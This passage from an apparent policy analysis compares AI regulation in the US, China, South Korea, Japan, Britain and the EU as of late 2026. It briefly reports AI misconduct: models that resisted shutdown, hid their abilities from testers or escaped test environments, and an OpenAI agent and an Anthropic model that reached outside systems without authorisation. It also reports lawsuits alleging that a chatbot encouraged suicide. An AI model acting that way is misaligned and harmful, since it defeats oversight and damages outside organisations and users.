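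Bores, a New York assemblymember and co-author of the RAISE Act, was the main target. By Sledge's count, the networks spent $21.3 million on his Democratic primary for Congress, more than two-fifths of their $50.7 million in primary spending. Stan's figures add up to slightly more. Bores lost, even though the two networks spent nearly twice as much supporting him as opposing him. Leading the Future helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and was not an opponent of frontier laws.

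The networks then mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the largest such effort, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans in the closest races lost regardless of which network had backed them, probably as much because it was a bad year for Republicans as because of anything related to AI.

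On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Both networks had formed around a dispute over rules for developers, but many voters cared more about a harm that neither network's founders had emphasised. Spending on advertising for a definition of risk could not make voters adopt it in 2026.

However, election results are an incomplete measure of the money's influence. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the super PACs backed by OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz aimed to block state rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them. A legislator who watched $8 million go into attacks on Bores might quietly decide not to file a bill. Bachrach and Baratz would look for influence in decisions like that, which election results don't record.

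### Do catastrophic-risk rules serve the large laboratories?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would have five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and controls on the overall pace of development. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block a training run or a release. States could set stricter rules, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the law.

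David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. He wrote that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports both his objection and the reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and alter them.

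Sacks is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. Suppose compliance costs every company $5 million a year. That is 0.025% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, 1% for one that earns $500 million, and 25% for a start-up that earns $20 million. Leading laboratories also already employ safety teams and publish much of what the law would require, so they would have less new work to do than a rival that does neither.

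The existing state laws avoid most of this problem because their revenue test exempts the start-up in the example from the most expensive duties. The burden is heaviest for companies just above the revenue line, such as a mid-sized developer that competes with the leaders. Illinois's audits add to that burden, so Kudon's objection to them is reasonable, though start-ups would face the audits only after they had grown.

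A lower computing threshold would cover more companies. In October, Sacks said that Anthropic had written a draft bill, then circulating in Congress, which treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The threshold is about a hundredth of the computing used for leading models, as Sacks noted in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more companies each year. Whether start-ups would bear the cost depends on whether such a law also has a revenue test.

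Newsom criticised frontier rules for leaving out small models, while Sacks criticised them for burdening small developers. A bill's sponsor cannot fully satisfy both, because raising the thresholds keeps start-ups out of the opposing coalition but leaves dangerous small models outside the law.

Critics on the left raise a different objection, about who writes the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that racing for market share is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Depending on how the rule is worded, a compulsory wait could protect the leading company's position by making everybody stop at once, or hurt the leader most by applying only to the strongest models and letting rivals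 catch up.

Anthropic has already delayed preparatory training of its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. These steps are voluntary and reversible, so they are modest evidence of sincerity. Amodei's refusal to trade away liability or state law is stronger evidence against the charge of regulatory capture, because a company seeking only protection would ask for a liability shield and a single national ceiling on regulation.

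Sacks would rely on product liability instead of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). That would spare careful small companies the fixed costs of getting approval. But a start-up with $50 million in assets could not pay for a $1 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit would deter it less than it should. And in California, start-up investors had fought liability more than anything else.

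OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the capture theory, that catastrophic-risk rules mainly serve large laboratories. The theory better explains why laboratories later began to endorse frontier laws, once sponsors had removed liability and the duties had come to resemble the companies' own practices. In June 2026, Amodei conceded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws had not been enough, and said that they had seemed to be all that was possible at the time.

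## Why other countries and international summits chose different risks

American frontier laws came out of bargaining among sponsors, companies and governors. China's binding AI rules came mostly from one regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which already controlled what people could publish online. South Korea put everyday and frontier risks into a single act, and Japan passed a law to promote AI. Britain did more than any other government to bring catastrophic risk to international summits but has no general AI statute. All four governments were looking at similar models, so differences in the technology can't explain why they regulated different harms.

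The texts below were all in force in early December 2026.

| Text and start date | Written by | Harms named | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, recommendation algorithms, March 2022 | CAC and three other agencies | Harmful content, addiction, unfair pricing | Socialist values, national security, lawful rights |
| China, generative AI, August 2023 | CAC and six other agencies | Banned content, discrimination, privacy loss | Healthy development, national security, public interest |
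| China, content labelling, September 2025 | CAC and three other agencies | Artificial content that people mistake for real | Healthy development, lawful rights, public interest |
| China, human-like companions, July 2026 | CAC and four other agencies | Banned content, self-harm, dependency, harm to minors | Healthy development, national security, lawful rights |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act, January 2026 | National Assembly | Danger to life, safety and basic rights; risks from models trained with very large amounts of computing | Rights and dignity, national competitiveness |
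| Japan, AI promotion law, 2025 | Cabinet, then the Diet | Crime, data leaks, copyright infringement | Better lives, economic growth |
| Britain, intimate-image offences, 2024 and 2026 | Parliament | Sharing or creating sexual images of adults without consent | Protection of victims, mostly women |

### China's binding rules on content

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in news feeds and shopping apps, begin by listing their aims. DigiChina's English translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), puts socialist values first, then national security and the public interest, then the rights of individuals. Chinese regulations often begin this way, so the order alone is weak evidence of priorities. The rules also protect consumers. According to China Justice Observer, a legal website, people have the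 right to switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags used to make them, and companies may not use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. China therefore had a binding rule against one form of algorithmic discrimination two years before Colorado passed its law.

China's rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content took effect in January 2023, and seven agencies issued rules on generative AI that July. Sidley's translation of the July rules, *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* (2023), lists the education minister and the head of the broadcasting regulator as signatories, along with the ministers for science, industry and public security. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang conclude that the measures address various risks of public-facing services, but particularly the safety of information content. In *How China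 Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) argue that control over politically sensitive content was the core driver of all China's binding AI rules up to then, and that privacy, discrimination and effects on work were supplementary concerns.

China's labelling rules require a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that might mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. More companies probably notice these rules than any other Chinese AI rules. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified during 2026, driven by labelling and new sector-specific rules.

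The choice of regulator helps explain these priorities, because a content regulator has staff and procedures for dealing with content. When the industry ministry led a different group of agencies in the spring of 2026, they produced rules requiring universities and companies to set up ethics committees. But the choice of regulator is not an independent cause, since the Communist Party itself gave AI to its internet regulator and would probably have insisted on political controls whichever ministry drafted the rules.

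### The companion rules

China's rules on companion chatbots resemble American state laws more closely than its earlier rules do. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not encourage suicide, induce emotional dependency or manipulate users into unreasonable decisions. They must remind users who show signs of addiction that they are talking to a machine, and after every two hours of continuous use they must show how long the user has been online. The rules also require special warnings and help for older users, whom California's SB 243 does not single out.

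In California, an operator that meets SB 243's conditions may offer a 15-year-old a chatbot that acts as a romantic partner. China bans offering one to any minor, and a 13-year-old there needs a parent's consent even for other kinds of companion chatbot. If a child of either age threatens self-harm, the Chinese provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but officials can also order a provider to stop offering the service. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach a million registered or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that providers have submitted these assessments. California relies more on lawsuits by injured users.

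In an interview in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), the researcher Xin Yanyan mentions cases around the world in which chatbots encouraged users to kill themselves. The American deaths may have influenced China's rules as well as California's, though Xin did not write the rules. But the list of prohibitions in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) begins with content that endangers national security or incites people to overthrow the socialist system, and suicide comes later.

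China's drafters also bargained over duties, though they had no legislature to persuade. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a draft from December 2025 required a human to take over a conversation in emergencies such as a suicide threat. The final text instead requires "necessary intervention measures" and leaves out productivity tools and tutoring bots. The newsletter attributes the changes to what industry could do at scale. However, the final text added a ban on virtual partners for minors. As with SB 243, the drafters kept the definition of harm but reduced what companies had to do about it, except where children were concerned.

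### China's guidance on catastrophic risk

Chinese officials have also described catastrophic risk in detail in non-binding documents. TC260, a standards committee working under the CAC's guidance, has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every year since 2024. Sheehan and Singer found nearly 30 risks in the 2025 version. That version warned that terrorists could learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from AI, and proposed keeping sensitive material out of training data. To guard against loss of control, it suggested "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. The researcher Wang Yingchun said in China Daily that the framework aimed to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

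TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published on 14 September, warns that AI has begun to improve itself, perhaps faster than people can foresee or control. One passage describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of test environments into real outside systems. Unlike the Western laws, the framework also lists the risk that "certain countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, so it treats American security policy as an AI safety problem.

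A legal scholar interviewed in 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) called the framework, which is not compulsory, a yardstick regulators can use to supervise companies. Such voluntary guidance may matter more in China than elsewhere. Sheehan and Singer expect the Chinese system to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the American one, and some Chinese labelling standards took effect within nine months of being planned.

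Standards on catastrophic risk have developed more slowly. AI Safety in China reported in 2025 that China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms. Legislators later added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law, but according to AI Safety in China, the clause created no new duties for developers.

State capacity and economic policy each explain part of the gap between the binding rules and the framework. Ignorance of catastrophic risk cannot explain it, because the CAC oversaw both the rules and the framework. The regulator could build content rules on an existing system of registration and moderation, whereas Sheehan and Singer describe the science of testing models as immature in China and elsewhere. Beijing also still gives economic development more weight than risk.

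The gap may be closing. On 29 June 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, called for better rules on safety testing and certification. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) interpreted this as preparation for controlling model releases. In November an official of the state planning agency promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) noted that China still lacks such a law. Two articles in state media in April opposed one, arguing that conditions were not yet right or that a systematic law was inadvisable, because it would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology.

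### South Korea combines the definitions, Japan mostly avoids them

South Korea's AI Basic Act resembles a combination of Colorado's discrimination law and California's frontier law. It lists high-impact uses, including hiring, loan decisions, medical devices, energy and drinking water. Companies that provide AI for these uses must manage risks, keep a human in charge and explain results where technically possible. Developers of models above a computing threshold must assess and reduce risks over the model's life and monitor for safety incidents. The government set the threshold by decree at 10^26 operations, the same as California's, and attached further conditions.

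A small hiring tool therefore falls under the first set of duties, and an advanced general-purpose model may fall under the second, even if nobody uses it for hiring. A company that used such a model to screen applicants could have both sets of duties. Unlike SB 53, the act sets no minimum number of casualties. Fines can reach 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose any for at least the first year.

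Party control explains this combination poorly. The National Assembly merged 19 bills and passed the result by 260 votes to 1 on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. Much of the act supports the AI industry, which gave both parties a reason to vote for it. Because the fines were so low, legislators may also have found it easier to include every definition of risk than to choose between them.

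In August 2024, journalists in South Korea exposed networks of chat groups in which users traded sexual deepfakes of classmates, colleagues and relatives. By the end of September, the National Assembly had made it a crime even to knowingly possess or watch such images, with up to three years in prison. As in the United States, legislators passed a law with real penalties quickly because the victims were identifiable and a criminal law already existed.

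Japan's government began with the problem that its companies and citizens were using AI less than those of other countries. The law it proposed, which the Diet passed in May 2025, sets up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national plan. Its principles mention crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. The government can investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and give companies guidance, but the law contains no fines and requires businesses only to cooperate with government policy. Japan can still punish fraud or defamation under older laws, so victims of present harms may have a remedy, but nobody has a specific duty to prevent a frontier model from causing a catastrophe.

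### Britain's turn to catastrophe in 2023

In March 2023 the British government published its "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation". Existing regulators would each apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, in their own fields. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a study of what governments mean by AI regulation, uses this policy as its example of regulation without binding requirements.

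The government's attention shifted within months. WiredGov's *AI governance must balance creativity with sensitivity* recorded that industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction at the end of May, just as Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was preparing to discuss AI rules with President Biden. Sunak announced a summit in June and set up a taskforce on frontier models. By October, the language of extreme risk had spread to work on everyday AI. A University of Cambridge (2023) policy brief was about systems that sort news feeds or classify medical images, but its glossary defined AI safety as efforts to stop AI "causing serious harm to humanity", which excludes problems such as a biased hiring tool.

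Cheung (2025) argues in *Generative AI, generating crisis* that this framing changed policy. Cheung focuses on the role of ideas and finds that Britain altered its approach in response to a perceived crisis and a supposed threat to all of humanity. Cheung regards the ability to set the digital agenda as a distinct form of power.

The timing supports Cheung's argument, but it also fits other motives. Britain had left the EU and wanted a diplomatic role that neither Brussels nor Washington had taken, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A bigger limit on the argument is that the government created an institute, spent money and hosted a summit, but placed no new legal duty on developers. Sunak had a large parliamentary majority and could have passed a law, yet he said in October 2023 that there was no rush to regulate. In February 2024, three months after the summit, the government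 confirmed its five principles, which had no statutory force. *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024* (Yadav, 2025) lists them.

Meanwhile, Parliament passed criminal laws on sexual images. Since January 2024 it has been an offence in England and Wales to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, including an image that only appears to show that person. Another act made it a crime to create such an image of an adult or ask someone else to, and ministers brought it into force in February 2026, weeks after the Grok scandal. Making sexual images of children was already illegal, whether or not the children were real. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for possessing or supplying AI tools designed to produce such images.

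These offences were easier to legislate than frontier rules because ministers could add them to sexual-offences law, where police, prosecutors and definitions of consent were already in place. Frontier models belonged to no established policy subsystem, so legislation on them would have needed a new regulator, new tests and a definition of which companies it covered.

### Four summits

In *Governance fix*, Ulnicane studies the British summit, the G7's Hiroshima process and OECD reports as the first international initiatives on generative AI. Some critics say these initiatives focused on managing risks and neglected what people want AI for. Later summit hosts responded to that objection, and safety was no longer at the top of the agenda.

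| Summit | Main concerns in the texts | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier models, especially through cyberattacks, biotechnology and disinformation; also bias and privacy | 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministerial statement; China took part but did not sign |
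| Paris, February 2025 | Unequal access, concentrated markets, effects on work, energy use | About 60 countries, including China; Britain and the United States refused |
| Delhi, February 2026 | Access to computing and skills, economic growth, energy efficiency; trustworthy AI as one of seven themes | More than 80 countries, including Britain, China and the United States |

A summit's host has considerable control over its agenda. Britain wanted to showcase its new taskforce on frontier risk. France wanted investment in European AI, and India spoke for countries that worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. A government that disliked the British agenda could venue shop with little effort by waiting for the next host.

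Signatories, like a bill's supporters, also have to agree on one text, so a larger group will often settle for vaguer language. This helps explain the Delhi summit, where the American delegation endorsed a declaration of voluntary aims while rejecting global governance of AI. It does not explain the Bletchley summit, where China and the United States both accepted a warning about catastrophe. They had little to lose by accepting it, because it imposed no duties on them.

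Britain and the United States gave different reasons for refusing to sign the Paris declaration. Vice-President J. D. Vance attacked excessive regulation and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A British spokesperson said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. Yadav treats both refusals as part of a turn towards deregulation. That is convincing for the United States, but Britain objected partly because the declaration ignored the risks Britain had raised at Bletchley. The British government may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the new Trump administration.

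### From safety to security

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Oldenburg and Papyshev include bias among its subjects. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and told the centre to study "demonstrable" risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

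Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names but kept much of the catastrophic-risk agenda, because security agencies and safety researchers both see weapons and cyberattacks as dangers. Bias and other social harms became a lower priority because they don't fit well with a security agency's idea of danger. The new names also made the institutes easier to defend to politicians who associated safety with regulation.

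The renaming did not give either body the power to stop a model's release. In March 2026 Chatham House (2026), a British foreign-policy institute, urged governments to give such bodies formal mandates to handle an AI crisis, not just advise and monitor, and to set the conditions for action in advance. When the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable that June, it used its trade powers, not any authority held by its testing centre.

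### A treaty on human rights

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, defined AI risk differently. In September 2024 it opened for signature the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The treaty covers discrimination, privacy and interference with democratic processes. Governments that ratify it must require assessments of these risks, consider whether to ban particular uses of AI, and provide remedies for people whose rights AI has violated. The treaty sets no computing threshold or minimum number of deaths.

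Britain, the EU and the Biden administration signed the convention on the first day. Signing does not bind a country to the convention's duties, and the United States has not ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

The treaty has a stronger legal form than any summit declaration, but negotiators accepted exceptions to get it. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. Each government also chooses whether to apply the treaty's obligations directly to private companies or to address the risks in another way consistent with the treaty's purpose. The United States had pushed for this flexibility. A country could therefore ratify the treaty while placing few new duties on AI developers, so the treaty does less to advance the present-harm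 framing than its title suggests.

### Did summit language become law?

South Korea is the most direct example of a summit commitment becoming law. At the Seoul summit, leaders agreed to cooperate through public institutes that test AI. South Korea opened its own institute that November, and the AI Basic Act, passed a month later, gave the institute a legal basis. The summit had less influence on the act's broader rules, because Korean legislators had already been working on AI bills for years.

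The Seoul summit also influenced California's SB 53, though less directly. At the summit, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would identify and limit severe risks from their models. Some of the largest developers had already published one, but others, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, did so only afterwards. SB 53 later required large frontier developers to publish such a framework and follow it. California's legislators noted that leading developers already published these documents voluntarily and that some companies' reporting was inadequate. The summit helped make the law's main requirement familiar to the companies that would have to comply, but it was not the only cause of SB 53, since the fight over SB 1047 was already under way.

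The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how, after the Bletchley summit, internationally connected policy entrepreneurs created the China AI Safety and Development Association, which could discuss frontier risk abroad and still fit domestic politics. The association cannot bind developers. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that on 6 November 2026 China's legislature ratified an agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization. China had proposed the organization, which gives Beijing its own international venue for defining AI's risks.

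Britain brought governments together over catastrophic AI risk, but it is the clearest case of summit language that did not become law. In the July 2024 King's Speech, which set out its legislative plans, the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. It had a majority of more than 150 seats, and Britain's own institute was already testing such models. Ministers repeatedly put off the bill while they pursued AI investment and closer relations with Washington, and testing for catastrophic risk still depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

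## How delay, amendment and enforcement change what a law reaches

British ministers put off their frontier bill before introducing it. In Colorado and the EU, lawmakers postponed duties they had already enacted, and dropped or weakened some of them. This stage of lawmaking tends to favour regulated companies, because their lawyers read every amendment, while most of the people a hiring law protects don't know it exists.

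### Colorado stops requiring companies to prevent discrimination

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024 but warned of a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), and wanted legislators to revise the law before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree during the regular session of 2025, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), and in a special session later that year they only moved the start date to 30 June 2026. Polis also backed the ten-year federal moratorium, which could have stopped Colorado from enforcing the law. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed the moratorium.

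In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI took the dispute to a federal court, an example of venue shopping. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. xAI gained time without winning the case, because Weiser agreed to hold off on enforcing the law. The court ordered him not to investigate or act on any violation committed up to 14 days after its ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covered any replacement law passed that session.

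Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, after both chambers passed it by overwhelming majorities. Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and a sponsor of both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive".

| | 2024 law, which never took effect | SB 26-189, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No such duty |
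| Internal checks | Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Neither |
| Discrimination that a deployer discovers | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No report |
| Before a decision | Notice to the person | Notice, which can be a prominent public one |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, normally an appeal | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, human review where commercially reasonable |
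| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, usually after a 60-day chance to fix the violation; this right to a second chance ends in 2030 |

Discrimination by automated tools lost the most coverage. Suppose a retailer's software marks down applicants over 50. Under the new law, the retailer must tell applicants about the software and explain each rejection, but the retailer doesn't have to check for age bias. A rejected 55-year-old may learn that the software ranked their application poorly, but can't tell from one explanation that it ranks most people over 50 poorly.

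Some sectors also lost coverage. Health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law are largely exempt, and the law generally treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to Colorado's 2021 rules on algorithms. Davis Wright Tremaine's list of covered decisions omits housing and legal services, which the 2024 law included. If that list is complete, a tenant rejected by a screening tool no longer has even the right to a notice.

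Older law fills part of the gap. Employers remain liable for unlawful discrimination, and under SB 26-189 courts must divide that liability between developer and deployer according to fault. Colorado's privacy act also requires some companies that profile people to disclose whether they have evaluated the profiling system for bias.

Two years after enacting a law about biased decisions, Colorado's legislators replaced it with one about unexplained decisions. Idaho's legislators had made much the same change to their bail bill before passing it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the repeal to worries about overregulation, citing the Trump administration's preemption efforts and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. These pressures may have helped the bill pass, but they can't have started the revision. Polis formed a working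 group soon after the original law passed in 2024, and EU negotiators reached their deal on the delay only a week before he signed the replacement.

### One European vote, opposite results for two harms

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 19 November 2025, was part of a wider campaign to cut regulation. The Council of the EU's press release *Artificial Intelligence* traces that campaign to two reports on Europe's economy and a 2024 call by EU leaders for a "simplification revolution". The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk rules to depend on when technical standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

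Negotiators failed to reach a deal on 28 April 2026 after 12 hours of talks, according to AgentScout's automated news tracker, *AI Regulation & Policy Tracker* (2026). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that they disagreed about Annex I of the AI Act, which lists products already covered by EU safety law. Manufacturers of these products faced two sets of rules. With the high-risk rules due to start in August, the negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

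The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act no longer directly governs machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. Lawmakers also weakened a duty already in force. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it sufficiently.

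The delay will exempt some tools for much longer than 16 months. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the rules take effect, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. A company that updates its software often will lose this exemption sooner.

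The same regulation added the ban on nudifier apps, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and also applies to systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers tools designed for these purposes, as well as general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the rule only by setting out to make the images. The ban on intimate images of adults excludes cartoonish pictures and edits that don't expose more of the person, such as a changed background.

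The same majority postponed protection from biased hiring tools and banned nudifier apps in a single vote, so party control cannot explain why the two harms were treated differently. Public feeling about the Grok images may have contributed. Cost may have too, because the ban affects few legitimate businesses while the high-risk rules affect employers, banks and schools across Europe. A third possible reason is that lawmakers could write the ban without waiting for technical standards.

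Lawmakers left in place the duties on systemic-risk models, which had applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained its power to enforce them on schedule a year later. The Omnibus also widened the role of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, by giving it sole supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. But the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by formal legal act. Providers can still rely on a code that has been assessed as adequate.

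### Questions and warnings from Brussels

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its model-evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) counts more than 30 recipients but dates the letters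 to 1 September.

Some of the questions concerned real escapes over the summer, when an OpenAI agent left its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By early December the Commission had announced no fine.

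Whether the Act covers these incidents is uncertain. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape during testing, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar doubts among legal experts. The Act's duties mostly fall on companies that put a model on the European market, and a model still in testing may not be on any market. The Commission's case is stronger if the escaped model was a version already on sale, or if the company's risk assessment should have foreseen the escape.

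Civil-society groups are still trying to influence how the rules work. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that they urged EU leaders in November to back full enforcement. That month the Act's official advisory forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera to represent non-commercial views, alongside a co-chair who represents business. Lázaro Cabrera had criticised the code of practice for making the assessment of discrimination optional.

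### AI statutes and older consumer law in the United States

There is less public evidence of enforcement under the American AI statutes. SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from public-records requests, and California will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Officials may therefore hold reports that the public has not seen. Developers may not have had to report the summer's break-ins anyway, because SB 53 rarely requires a report when a loss of control injures nobody.

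The platform duties in the TAKE IT DOWN Act began only in May 2026, so the Federal Trade Commission has had little time to build cases. Enforcement of SB 243 depends largely on lawsuits by injured users. Epstein Becker Green (2026) describes many state duties on employers and health-care providers as already enforceable, but reports no penalties under them.

State officials have also turned to older law. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

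A claim that a company misled its customers does not depend on a statutory definition of AI risk, so it does not have to meet a computing threshold or a minimum number of deaths. It can cover an adult who followed bad medical advice, for example, which SB 243 does not. Attorneys general can therefore use such claims to act on harms that legislators left out or have postponed addressing.

But this kind of claim depends on what the company told its customers. It is hard to accuse a firm of deceiving anyone about bias if it never promised an unbiased hiring tool. Cases also begin after people have been hurt, and they can take years. A court might eventually order OpenAI to change ChatGPT, but the order would not bind OpenAI's rivals, whereas a statute would.

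### Many deployers or few developers

Discrimination bills are hard to pass because so many groups oppose them, which may also make the bills easier to postpone. If so, legislators would delay duties on many ordinary businesses more often than duties on a few large developers. The table compares seven duties.

| Duty | Who must comply | Original start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, algorithmic discrimination | Developers and many deployers | February 2026 | Delayed to June 2026, then repealed |
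| EU, high-risk uses | Many providers and deployers | August 2026 | Delayed 16 months |
| EU, AI in regulated products | Many manufacturers | August 2027 | Delayed 12 months |
| EU, machine-readable marks on AI content | Providers of generative AI | August 2026 | Delayed four months for existing systems |
| EU, disclosure of deepfakes | Many deployers | August 2026 | On time |
| EU, systemic-risk models | A few developers | August 2025 | On time |
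| California SB 53 | A few developers | January 2026 | On time |

The table mostly supports the hypothesis. Lawmakers delayed three of the four duties that apply to large groups of businesses and neither of the duties that apply to only a few developers. But seven duties are a small sample, and three of the delays come from one regulation. Large developers can also get extra time when legislators first write a law, as when Illinois gave frontier developers until 2028 to prepare for its framework and audit duties.

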